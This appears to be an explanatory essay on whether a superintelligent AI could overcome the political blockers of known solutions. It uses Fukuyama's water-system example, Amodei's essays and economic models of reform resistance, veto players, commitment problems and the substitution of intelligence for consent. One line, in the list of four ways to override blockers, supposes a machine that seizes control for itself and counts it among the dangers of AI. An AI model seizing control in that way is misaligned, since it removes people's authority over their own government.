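# Could a superintelligent AI overcome the political obstacles that block known solutions to social problems?

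## The dispute and what each side claims

Many social problems persist although people know how to reduce them. Poor cities still lack clean water long after engineers learned to supply it, and the world still burns fossil fuels although renewable energy is cheaper. Usually someone would lose from the solution, has the power to refuse it, or does not want to pay for it. As AI systems have become more capable, their makers and critics have begun to argue over whether a sufficiently intelligent machine could overcome these obstacles. Some expect that enough intelligence will find a way, while others reply that a lack of intelligence was never the reason these problems persisted.

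Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including social and political ones. A machine that outdid people only at science would leave the political obstacles in place. A known solution is a measure that experts broadly agree would reduce a problem and that is technically possible today. A blocker is a person, group or office whose refusal or resistance prevents a known solution from being carried out. The term does not imply blame, and a blocker can be a waterworks employee who fears losing a job or an armed gang.

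### Fukuyama's water system

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama described a presentation by an engineer at a leading AI firm. The engineer suggested that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human cognitive abilities, would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answered that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but that various people keep cities from building one. Residents do not want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners dread months of torn-up streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and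 are ready to use violence against anyone who interferes.

This is one of three arguments in an essay mostly about economic growth. The other two are about the planet's material limits and the slow trial and error of making physical things. Fukuyama leaves open whether superintelligence is possible but assumes it is for the sake of argument, so his point about water does not depend on doubt about the technology.

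Fukuyama's strong claim is that a superintelligent machine might understand the city's problems, but "it will have no way of overcoming them." The essay's title and subtitle make a weaker claim, that intelligence is not enough and that AI cannot build a new society by itself. The weak claim is hard to dispute, and the leading optimist does not dispute it. The strong claim is more interesting, but Fukuyama supports it more by listing obstacles than by arguing that each one is immovable. Cities that have good water today also had taxpayers, employees and ministers who could have objected, so such people do sometimes give in. For the strong claim to hold, they would have to give in to something other than intelligence, such as money, force, an election or a cholera outbreak.

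That is a serious position, but the definition of superintelligence gives reason to doubt it. Canvassing a neighbourhood, settling a labour dispute and holding a coalition together are at least largely cognitive tasks, so a superintelligence would do them better than the best human organiser. Fukuyama says we lack an implementation plan for a particular city, but it is odd to assume that a machine that might be unusually good at planning couldn't produce one. Presumably he means a plan that the people concerned would let anyone carry out.

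### Others who share the doubt

Dean W. Ball, who later worked on AI policy at the White House, had raised a similar objection some months earlier in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for the magazine Arena. His examples were the structure of American healthcare and of defence procurement. He wrote that an AI system might have creative ideas for reforming them, but that humans have had such ideas for decades and lack the political will to act on them, and "it is not obvious that intelligence itself solves this bottleneck." His claim is more careful than Fukuyama's because it only puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Ball makes this objection even though he expects a lot from AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

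*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses climate change as its example. The paper comes from the school of economics that wants rich countries to stop pursuing growth as a goal. O'Neill and colleagues argue that humanity already has the technologies it needs, and that renewables already cost less than fossil fuels. The remaining barriers, they argue, are economic structures, misinformation and vested interests, meaning groups that would lose from the change. "The issue isn't knowledge, it's action," they write. Like Ball, they make only the weak form of the claim: AI may offer new solutions, but nothing guarantees that anyone will use them. Their example is more awkward for optimists than Fukuyama's, which is a water system that a poor city may be unable to afford. If opponents can effectively resist a technology that is already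 cheaper, then lowering the price of a remedy will not always get it adopted.

The newsletter writer Caitlin Johnstone (2026) goes furthest in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, written in September 2026 in reply to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had said that superintelligence would create opportunities for everyone. Johnstone argues that humanity has for generations had the means to end extreme poverty and stop wrecking the biosphere, but that people with power and money actively prevent it, and that greater intelligence won't make plutocrats less greedy or politicians less corrupt. The piece is a polemic and offers little evidence for this sweeping diagnosis. It also assumes that the powerful would have to become better people before anything could change, which is doubtful, because laws and competitors have often constrained greedy people without making them less greedy. Johnstone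 also makes a point that Fukuyama doesn't, which is that the people blocking change would have superintelligence too and might use it to tighten their hold on power.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi (2026) raise a related doubt about public administration. They see no promise that artificial general intelligence will produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy." This matters because even a willing government has to act through its bureaucracy.

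### Amodei's answer

The main statement of the opposite view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It came out a year before Fukuyama's essay, and Fukuyama does not mention it. Amodei tries to work out what AI could do for the world in the five to ten years after it becomes "powerful". By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

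The system Amodei has in mind can also do anything a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and giving directions to people. Fukuyama may be picturing a different machine, one that only produces an answer, which the city then ignores. If someone gave it the authority, Amodei's system could draft the bond issue, telephone every household and sit through the union talks. Whether any of that would help is an open question, but the objection that "we already know the answer" is weaker against a system that can act.

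Amodei asks how much greater intelligence would help with each task and what else limits progress on it. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, and what he calls constraints from humans, meaning laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He says regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the impact of technologies that work well, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. He does not expect AI to override such limits. An aligned AI, one that acts within the intentions and limits of the people it legitimately serves, would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get its way.

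He claims that other factors hold intelligence back at first, but that over time "intelligence itself increasingly routes around" them, even if they never fully dissolve. In his example of clinical trials, AI might help improve the trial system, create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until human trials become cheaper and less necessary. For malaria, he argues that a vaccine people need only once is easier to distribute than a drug they must take at every infection, and that releasing altered mosquitoes might take one or a few central actions, while treatment means reaching millions of individuals. On climate change, he expects better technology to make many of the objections "moot".

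Ball addresses clinical trials directly and is unconvinced. He says AI will no doubt produce ideas for reforming the US drug regulator, but whether those ideas will matter in the political process is a separate question. This seems a fair objection to the first of Amodei's suggestions, since someone in government still has to adopt a better trial system. It is a weaker objection to science that needs fewer trials to begin with.

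Amodei also appeals to history. Top-down campaigns eradicated smallpox, and several East Asian economies grew at about 10 percent a year late in the twentieth century after human planners made a few key policy choices, such as pursuing export-led growth. He infers that intelligence improves such decisions and that AI could make them better. This only partly supports his case, because those planners already had influence over their governments or were part of them. Fukuyama's objection is that having a clever plan does not give anyone the political power to carry it out.

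### How much Amodei concedes

Amodei is less confident that AI can bring about economic development than that it can invent technology, because the economy involves so many constraints from humans. He writes that corruption worsens poverty and poverty breeds more corruption, so any plan that AI draws up has to account for both, as well as for weak institutions. He does not think that governments will or should hand economic policy over to an AI. He hopes for 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, but calls this a "dream scenario". Half of that growth would come from the natural spread of new technology and half from better economic decisions, which would depend on governments taking the AI's advice. He considers it an important question how to get governments to take that advice while respecting their right to govern themselves, but he leaves it open.

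Amodei concedes even more on democracy. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. Better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular. He does imagine giving every dissident an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and he thinks more intelligence would improve skills like Popović's. Yet he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he writes that it is deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI will give them.

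Amodei's remarks about people who refuse new technology may contain his most important concession. He thinks it wrong to coerce them, but he is not very worried, since individuals adopt most health and consumer technologies in the end. He notes that the technologies that really get stuck, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Fukuyama's example, a municipal water system, also depends on such decisions, so the two men are closer on it than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both accept that intelligence alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether it can help overcome such obstacles at all, and how soon.

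Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes, when AI would put many times more intellectual labour into a topic than our whole civilisation has so far. This is the opposite of Fukuyama's "no way", but it has the same weakness, because being unable to rule out a route is not the same as having found one.

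### What the record of 2026 can and cannot settle

AI systems can now do some of the most difficult intellectual work. In January 2025, Ball judged that OpenAI's o3 model seemed to perform among the very best human coders and mathematicians, and AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics. Billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, even though most of what would help them has long been known.

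This contrast does little to support the sceptics. A proof needs nobody's consent, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how AI would fare where people can refuse, for example by striking or withholding funding. The failures are weak evidence too, because today's systems are not superintelligent in the sense defined above, no city has put one in charge of getting its pipes laid, and a water system takes years to build even when everyone is in favour. The comparison is also skewed because a problem drops off the list of blocked problems once someone finds a way around the blocker, so the list contains only problems that have resisted every attempt so far.

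### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "overcoming" an obstacle as a single thing. In Fukuyama's city it could mean any of the following:

1. Could AI change the blockers' minds? Residents might accept higher charges if someone showed them, patiently and in terms they trusted, what bad water already costs them.
2. Could AI make their consent unnecessary? If a household purifier became cheap enough, nobody would need to dig up the street, and the finance minister's refusal would matter much less.
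3. Could AI buy their consent? The city might guarantee the waterworks employees an income, provided they believed that the guarantee would survive the next election.
4. Could AI override them? Voters whom it helped to organise might turn the minister out, and the police might break up the water mafia. At the far end of this path is a machine that seizes control for itself, which belongs among the dangers of AI and not among its uses.

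When Fukuyama says "no way", he rejects all four ways of dealing with opponents: persuading them, paying them off, coercing them and making their consent unnecessary. His example supports rejecting some of these more than others. Armed water sellers are unlikely to be persuaded, but a cheap purifier would take their customers without their consent. Johnstone's argument that cleverness cannot cure greed applies mainly to persuasion. Most of Amodei's examples involve making consent unnecessary, though the slow decline of fossil fuels should make him less confident in that approach. He says less about paying off those who would lose within a country, and he refuses to coerce individuals. Johnstone's other point, that the blockers will have AI of their own, applies to all four, though perhaps least to the purifier, which works the same whoever objects to it.

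## How a known solution stays blocked

Which of those four ways could work depends on why the pipes are not in the ground already. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied why useful reforms fail and have found several causes. Most blocked cities probably have more than one.

### A few large losses against many small gains

In a hypothetical city, one million households buy their water from tankers. Switching to piped water would be worth $100 a year to each household. Each would pay $40 a year for it, enough to cover the whole cost of the system, leaving it $60 better off. Five hundred tanker operators would lose their customers, and 2,000 water utility employees would lose part of their pay to automation.

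| Group | Number | Yearly gain or loss for each | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000,000 | +$60 | +$60 million |
| Tanker operators | 500 | −$80,000 on average | −$40 million |
| Utility workers | 2,000 | −$5,000 | −$10 million |
| Whole city | | | +$10 million |

The pipes would make the city $10 million a year better off, but one household has only $60 at stake, too little for most people to give up an evening at a council meeting. One operator has $80,000 at stake, which is enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

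A million households often fail to outweigh 500 operators, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign for the pipes succeeds, every household gets water, including those that gave nothing. Suppose winning costs $1 million, or $10 from each of 100,000 households. One household's $10 barely changes the odds, so each household does best by keeping its money and leaving the campaign to its neighbours. The campaign therefore never starts, although all of them would gladly pay $10 for certain success. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a common interest unless something compels their members or rewards those who take part.

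The same reasoning should also apply to the tanker operators, since there are 500 of them. An operator asked for $2,000 towards a $1 million fund would also hope that the others pay. But the $80,000 is an average, and if one fleet owner stands to lose $2 million, that owner would pay for the whole campaign alone and the smaller operators would benefit for free. An armed water mafia can also force its members to contribute. So the operators' strength depends on more than unequal stakes. It also requires either a few owners with very large potential losses or an organisation that can discipline its members.

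Dani Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), proposed a rough way to measure how hard such conflicts make a reform, by counting the pesos that change hands for every peso the country gains. For the removal of a 50 percent import tariff, with plausible figures for the rest of the economy, the ratio is about five. It is also five in the imaginary city, where the losers give up $50 million and the city as a whole gains $10 million.

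The ratio drops sharply in a crisis. If ending very high inflation would raise everybody's income by 10 percent, a government can combine the tariff cut with anti-inflation measures, and the package's ratio falls well below one. Rodrik thinks this helps to explain how Latin American governments in the 1980s got trade reforms past industries that had depended on protection for decades. A cholera outbreak might similarly help a government get water pipes approved. Yet Rodrik also distrusts the popular theory that crises cause reform, because its defenders can always reply that a country that hasn't reformed hasn't suffered enough. The theory also doesn't explain why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first sign of trouble while Brazil's let the country come close to hyperinflation several times.

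Whether a government can carry out a known solution may depend partly on how many strong opponents it faces. Amodei credits East Asia's rapid growth to a few good decisions by planners. Rodrik points out that income and land in those countries were distributed unusually equally around 1960, so their governments rarely had to fight powerful industrialists or landowners. More equal countries did grow faster over the next three decades, but nobody had shown directly that politics was the reason. If Rodrik is right, the planners' intelligence mattered partly because so few people could obstruct them.

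### Not knowing who will lose

*Resistance to Reform*, by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), showed that a majority of sensible voters can reject a reform that would benefit the majority. Lobbying cannot explain such a vote. Rodrik's 1996 survey gives the simplest version of their argument.

A hundred people vote on a reform. It would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 people $1 each, a net gain of $206. If everyone knew which group they belonged to, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know that their group contains two winners and 49 losers, but none of them can tell which they are. Each works out the average result for the group:

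(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51 = −$0.76

Each of the 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so they all vote no and the reform fails. In the original 1991 paper's example, 60 percent of voters work in the threatened industry. A third of them would gain 0.2 each and two thirds would lose 0.2, so each expects to lose 0.067, and together they vote the reform down.

These voters resist the reform even though they know its total effect exactly and do not mind taking a fair gamble. People who disliked risk would resist even more.

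Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. Fernandez and Rodrik give a second example in which 70 percent of voters will lose a little and 30 percent will gain a lot. Nine voters in ten do not know which group they will be in, but they expect a small gain on average, so the reform passes. Repeated voting still favours the existing arrangement, because people find out how a reform affects them only once it is in force. They can then repeal it, but if they reject it at the outset, they learn nothing that would give them a reason to vote differently next time.

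Antonio Ciccone (2004), in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform*, objected that after a reform, people move into the activities it makes more profitable and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge. This weakens the case that voters will undo reforms, but the effect can't help a reform that never passes.

The best evidence for the theory comes from trade. Fernandez and Rodrik note that authoritarian governments opened up trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s. In each case, business opposed the change and later became its firmest defender. This pattern fits the theory, because many firms may not have known they would gain, but it doesn't prove it. The same pattern would appear if the losing firms had gone bankrupt and stopped complaining.

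In the 100-person vote, it would be enough to convince two people that they will win. A machine that could forecast how a reform would affect each person might do this without changing anyone's values or paying anyone. But in the 1991 model, workers learn whether they are good at a new trade only after they have paid to train for it, so the information a forecaster needs may not exist in time. And in the second example, an accurate forecast would defeat the reform by showing 70 percent of voters that they would lose.

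### When many people have to agree

A veto player is an actor who must agree, by law or in practice, before policy can change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis distinguished institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, from partisan ones, such as a party whose votes a coalition needs. In the United States a new law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two thirds of both chambers if the president objects, while in Greece it needs only the parliament's. His book *Veto Players* (2002) used this idea to compare the political institutions of countries that otherwise have little in common.

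The number of vetoes matters less when their holders want similar things. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three offices must agree on a city's annual water charge, which is now $20. The council would like $35, the mayor $40 and the finance minister $60, and each prefers the charge closest to its ideal. The council would accept anything between $20 and $50, because $50 is as far above its ideal as $20 is below it. The mayor would go up to $60 and the minister up to $100, so all three prefer any charge between $20 and $50 to the present one. A fourth office with an ideal of $45 would also accept all of those charges, so its veto would make no difference. But if an election produced a council that wanted $15, no increase could pass, even if the mayor and the minister still wanted one.

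This agrees with *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, which gives the general result that policy tends to be more stable when veto players are numerous and want different things. Predicting what they will choose also requires knowing who makes the proposal. With the first council, the mayor would propose $40 and get it. The finance minister would propose just under $50, the most that the council would accept.

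A clever adviser could help when a range of acceptable terms exists but nobody has noticed it, which must happen fairly often when the subject is more complicated than a single price. Better drafting won't create such a range where none exists, so somebody has to add another benefit to the bargain or find a water supply that the council does not control.

Among Fukuyama's objectors, the finance minister comes closest to holding a formal veto. The utility workers may have a veto in practice if they can strike. The business owners who dread the roadworks may have no veto, but a councillor who has one may listen to them.

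### Rulers who fear losing power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) challenge the usual story about vested interests by asking why a group strong enough to stop a new technology would not let it in and tax the proceeds. They argue that powerful people can accept economic losses if they keep their power, because they can use it to claim a share of the gains. They block change when it threatens their power.

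In their model, a monopolist also controls the government and has to decide whether to keep out a rival with better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival when

(q − s) × T + P − s × R > C

Here q is the chance of staying in power after blocking and s is the chance of staying in power after letting the rival in. T stands for the spoils of office, P for the profit from the old technology, R for the tax a ruler could raise from the new one, and C for the cost of blocking. In an invented example, T is 100, P is 20, R is 30 and C is 5. If the monopolist is certain to stay in power either way, q and s both equal 1. The left side is 20 − 30 = −10, so the monopolist lets the rival in and collects the tax. With an equally good technology, but a 90 percent chance of staying in power after blocking and only a 60 percent chance after letting the rival in, the left side becomes 30 + 20 − 18 = 32,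 and the monopolist blocks.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire only 501. Landowners in all four places stood to lose from industry, which raised wages and pulled workers off the land. British landowners did not resist it, since they expected the House of Lords to protect them. The German landed nobility allied with the new industrialists and obtained tariffs on farm produce. The Habsburg and Russian rulers feared that factories and railways would bring revolution. Russia changed its policy only after defeat in the Crimean War showed that backwardness was dangerous too.

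Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of these differences speculative. Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which would have kept its railways short under any ruler. Still, the tsars' fears were reasonable, because industry brought unrest to the cities, and a revolution followed in 1905.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, added that rulers are most likely to block improvements when they have some protection from competition but still worry about losing their position. Rulers who face strong competition adopt improvements because voters or rivals would otherwise remove them, while rulers with a very firm grip on power adopt them because they have nothing to fear. A mayor who wins elections by sending water tankers to loyal districts might be in the middle group, since pipes would bring water to everyone and leave the mayor with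 nothing to hand out. Explaining the benefits of piped water to the mayor would achieve little, and an accurate forecast of its political effects might even make the mayor more determined to stop it.

The tanker operators would lose money but hold no office, and Acemoglu and Robinson found few cases in which purely economic losers stopped a major economic change. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed the machines that were replacing them, failed. Yet protected industries have kept tariffs in place for decades. The difference may be one of scale, since a handful of businesses could hardly stop industrialisation but might well stop one city from laying pipes, especially if they are armed or have friends on the council.

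### Promises that nobody can enforce

In the imaginary city, the winners could compensate the losers. Raising the water charge from $40 to $90 would bring in an extra $50 million a year, enough to replace all the money that the operators and utility workers lose. Each household would still be $10 ahead, so nobody would have a financial reason to object.

The operators would still be wise to refuse. They can foresee that once the pipes are in and the tankers are scrapped, they will have nothing left to bargain with, and a council that answers to a million households could cancel the payments to save each household $50 a year. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. The operators might also break a deal, by taking a single payment to close down and then coming back the following year to threaten the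 pipes.

The same difficulty arises in the 100-person vote. The 49 people who know they will win could promise to pay about 80 cents each, which would be enough to win the others' support. But after the reform, the 51 winners form a majority and no longer need the losers' votes. Rodrik points out that the losers know this beforehand, so they don't believe the promise.

Compensating a ruler is harder still. The tsar might have accepted industry in return for a guaranteed share of its profits, but whoever held power afterwards could have cancelled the guarantee. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a 2003 paper by Acemoglu, which made the general argument that no outside authority can enforce a government's bargains as a court enforces a company's contracts. Some theorems in economics predict that people will always reach a deal that benefits everyone, but they assume that such promises hold. *The Political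 Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of one of these theorems, in which players reached better results when they had more ways to bind themselves, even if doing so meant that power had to change hands.

The city has no way to bind next year's council to this year's promise, even though it has enough money and the plan is not hard to think of.

### When ordinary people decline

Some solutions fail without any organised opponent because too many ordinary people are unwilling to accept the cost or effort, a problem called collective unwillingness. For example, the first obstacle on Fukuyama's list is that residents do not want to pay more for water.

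This obstacle doesn't appear in the invented figures, where every household values the water at more than it costs. Real households that value it that highly might still refuse a connection because they have no cash when the fee is due, because they once paid for a tap that ran dry, or because they are used to the tanker. But for a family that values piped water at only $30 and faces a charge of $40, the pipes are a bad purchase. Calling that family a blocker assumes that experts know better than the family what the water is worth, and people sometimes dispute whether a "solution" is one.

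Poland's market reforms of January 1990 show how public support for reform can change. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who advised the government, held that everyone opposes freeing prices until somebody has done it. The public strongly supported the programme for the first few months, but support fell after May 1990, and in 1993 voters returned the former Communists to power. The political scientist Adam Przeworski blamed unemployment and the lack of protection against it. Rodrik finds Przeworski's statistics unconvincing, because they rest on at most 20 observations of things that were all steadily rising or falling anyway. He still thinks the explanation is plausible, because the Czech government made similar reforms without high unemployment and stayed popular.

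If that is right, many Poles were objecting specifically to the risk of losing their jobs, which a government could have insured them against. According to Rodrik, the former Communists then left most of the reforms in place, which suggests that people may put up with a change they would not have chosen.

### How much of the conflict is a lack of information

Fukuyama's distinction between knowledge and politics is less sharp than it seems. Engineers may know all they need to about pipes while the people affected know very little about how the pipes would affect them. Two of the 51 voters who reject the reform are voting against their own interest, though the 51 look like an interest group defending itself.

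Missing information can also prolong a fight over who should pay. Rodrik describes a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which two groups suffer from high inflation and want it to end, but the first to give in will pay the larger share of the new taxes. Neither knows how much the other is suffering, so each waits, hoping the other will give in, and the waiting makes both poorer. Their interests do conflict, but much of the delay comes from what they don't know about each other. A water utility and its union could spend years in the same position.

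It can also make compensation more expensive. In another model that Rodrik discusses, by Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland, a government wants to move workers out of state firms but cannot tell who would do well elsewhere. If all the workers have to agree, it must pay each of them as much as the worst-placed worker would lose. Suppose half of the 2,000 utility workers in the imaginary city would lose $9,000 a year and the other half $1,000. The average loss is still $5,000, but every worker has a reason to claim $9,000, so the bill for the workers rises from $10 million to $18 million. After the city has also paid the tanker operators, the households keep $2 million of their $60 million, or $2 each.

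Better forecasts could remove only some of these obstacles. Rodrik warns against explaining bad policy by ignorance. Turkey went through four cycles of boom and bust in four decades, and it takes no expertise to see that overspending can end badly. The tanker operators know what they would lose, and so did the tsars. People also have to believe a forecast before it can change their vote, and they may not trust one from the city hall that wants the pipes. But the sceptics' list of obstacles includes both people who would be worse off and people who only fear they would be, and better information could help with the second group.

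The table sorts the causes by what would remove them.

| What would remove the cause | Cause | Example in the water city | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Uncertainty about who will lose | Workers who cannot tell whether they would keep their jobs | They may not believe the forecast, or it may show that they will lose |
| Money | Large losses for a few, small gains for many | Tanker operators who lose $80,000 each | Each household would rather that others paid |
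| Money, or information | Unwillingness to pay or change habits | Families who cannot afford the connection fee or doubt that the tap will run | Some may not want the water at that price |
| A trusted promise | Deals that nobody can enforce | Operators who expect the council to stop their payments | A later council can change the rules |
| A trusted promise, or force such as defeat at an election | Rulers who fear losing power | A mayor who wins votes by handing out tanker water | No one may be able to guarantee the mayor's future |
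| A path without a veto | Many veto players who want different things | A council, a mayor and a minister who cannot agree on a charge | The new path may need somebody else's permission |
| Force, used lawfully | Violent resistance | Armed water sellers who threaten the pipe layers | The police may be too weak, or in the sellers' pay |

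## When more intelligence stops helping

How much a superintelligence could do for a city without piped water depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. This means how much more someone can achieve, or how much sooner, with more intelligence and all else equal. He compares it to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. Economists have long studied the marginal returns to labour, land and capital. Amodei thinks people should now do the same for intelligence, and look for the other things that become scarce when it is plentiful.

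### What else a task needs

Amodei lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide at their own pace, and an experiment that builds on an earlier one has to wait for it. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not supply the measurements. Third, some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so if an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Fourth, physical laws set fixed limits, such as the speed of light. The fifth limit is constraints from humans, which include most of the obstacles in Fukuyama's city.

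Most of these limits loosen over time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator to get the missing data. In Amodei's account, only physical laws stay absolute. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks even this will matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit progress.

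Human constraints can look like the easiest to loosen, since a regulator can change a rule but can't speed up the growth of a cell culture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example. A key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the drug regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait out those 15 days unless whoever wrote the rule shortened the notice.

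MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI will speed up technology but not people, which would have the same effect as slowing people down. They call this asymmetric acceleration. They ask the reader to imagine the past hundred years with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A city council would then have a tenth of the usual time to consider each plan. AI advisers might help, but they still expect the pace of human thought and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions.

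Amodei judges whether a task has high returns to intelligence by looking at how people succeeded at it before. In biology, a tiny number of researchers made the great discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more.

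This evidence is harder to interpret in politics. If a mediator repeatedly settled strikes that others had failed to settle, that would be a sign of skill, and Amodei thinks Popović's talent for undermining dictators is similar. But a delay in politics doesn't mean what it does in biology, because CRISPR went unused until somebody noticed what it could do, whereas the water pipes are held up because people haven't agreed to them. The difference isn't absolute, since Amodei says that scientists have often delayed discoveries for years by not supporting promising work.

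The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that he expects slower progress because he sees human imperfections and present institutional and legal constraints as "more binding than Dario does". The two men could agree on what limits progress and still disagree about how much a particular limit matters.

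### Can intelligence stand in for consent?

Economists have a standard formula for tasks that need two inputs, and it can make this disagreement more exact. For a blocked solution it would be

Y = [a × I^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the result, such as the kilometres of pipe a city lays in a year. I is intelligence, and H is human consent and cooperation. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of intelligence in the task. The exponent ρ (rho) is at most 1, and the higher it is, the more easily one input can replace the other. Suppose a is ½ and I, H and Y all start at 1, their level today.

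If ρ is −1, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/H). With consent held at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 100 gives 2 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.98, and the result stays below 2 however much further intelligence rises. If ρ is 0.5, the formula becomes (½√I + ½√H)². The same rise in intelligence gives 5.5², or about 30, and the result can grow without limit as intelligence increases.

| Intelligence (I) | Consent (H) | Result if ρ = −1 | Result if ρ = 0.5 |
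|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 33 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When intelligence is plentiful and ρ is −1, doubling consent almost doubles the result, and without any consent the city can lay no pipe. If ρ is 0.5 instead, doubling consent adds only about 8 percent, and the city could lay 25 times as much pipe as today without anyone's consent. Fukuyama's "no way" implies that ρ is well below zero. Amodei's claim that intelligence can gradually overcome other limits implies that ρ rises over time. If ρ rose from −1 this year to 0.5 in twenty years while consent stayed the same, a hundredfold rise in intelligence would double the result at first and multiply it by 30 later.

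A ceiling can be high. If consent has a weight of only a tenth, the result can grow almost tenfold even with ρ at −1. So a sceptic has to show both that consent matters a lot and that nothing can replace it. The clearest case is a formal veto, such as a permit that only the minister can sign. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result becomes the smaller of the two inputs. The permit is close to this limit because better drafting does nothing until the minister signs.

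These calculations hold consent (H) fixed, but people can change their minds. With ρ at −1 the ceiling is twice H, so an AI that tripled consent by persuading people or offering them a fair deal would raise the ceiling from 2 to 6. H could also fall. The mayor who wins votes by handing out tanker water might resist harder as the pipes came closer. Intelligence could help either by replacing consent, as a cheap household purifier would, or by winning more of it. The calculations clarify the disagreement but can't settle it, because economists have no agreed estimate of ρ for consent, and consent comes in discrete votes and signatures.

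### A model of intelligence saturation

In their Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply the same formula to the whole economy, replacing consent with physical output. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery, classroom teaching and live advocacy in court count as physical, even though they require a lot of thought.

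Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two sectors. AI can take over all the tasks in the intelligence sector. Kording and Marinescu assume that machines replace people much less easily in the physical sector, because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, while the price of having AI do a given task was halving roughly every six months.

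In the paper's main case, ρ is −0.67, so total output levels off if AI grows without limit while physical output stays fixed. The paper calls this intelligence saturation. For example, a smarter control system can reduce waste in a car factory, but it can't build a car without steel. If ρ is above zero, total output never levels off, even with physical output fixed.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, total output can still grow about elevenfold before it saturates, if the physical sector has a weight of only 0.2 and both inputs start at 1. They chose that weight for illustration, so the elevenfold figure is not a forecast. But someone could accept their whole argument and still expect enormous changes.

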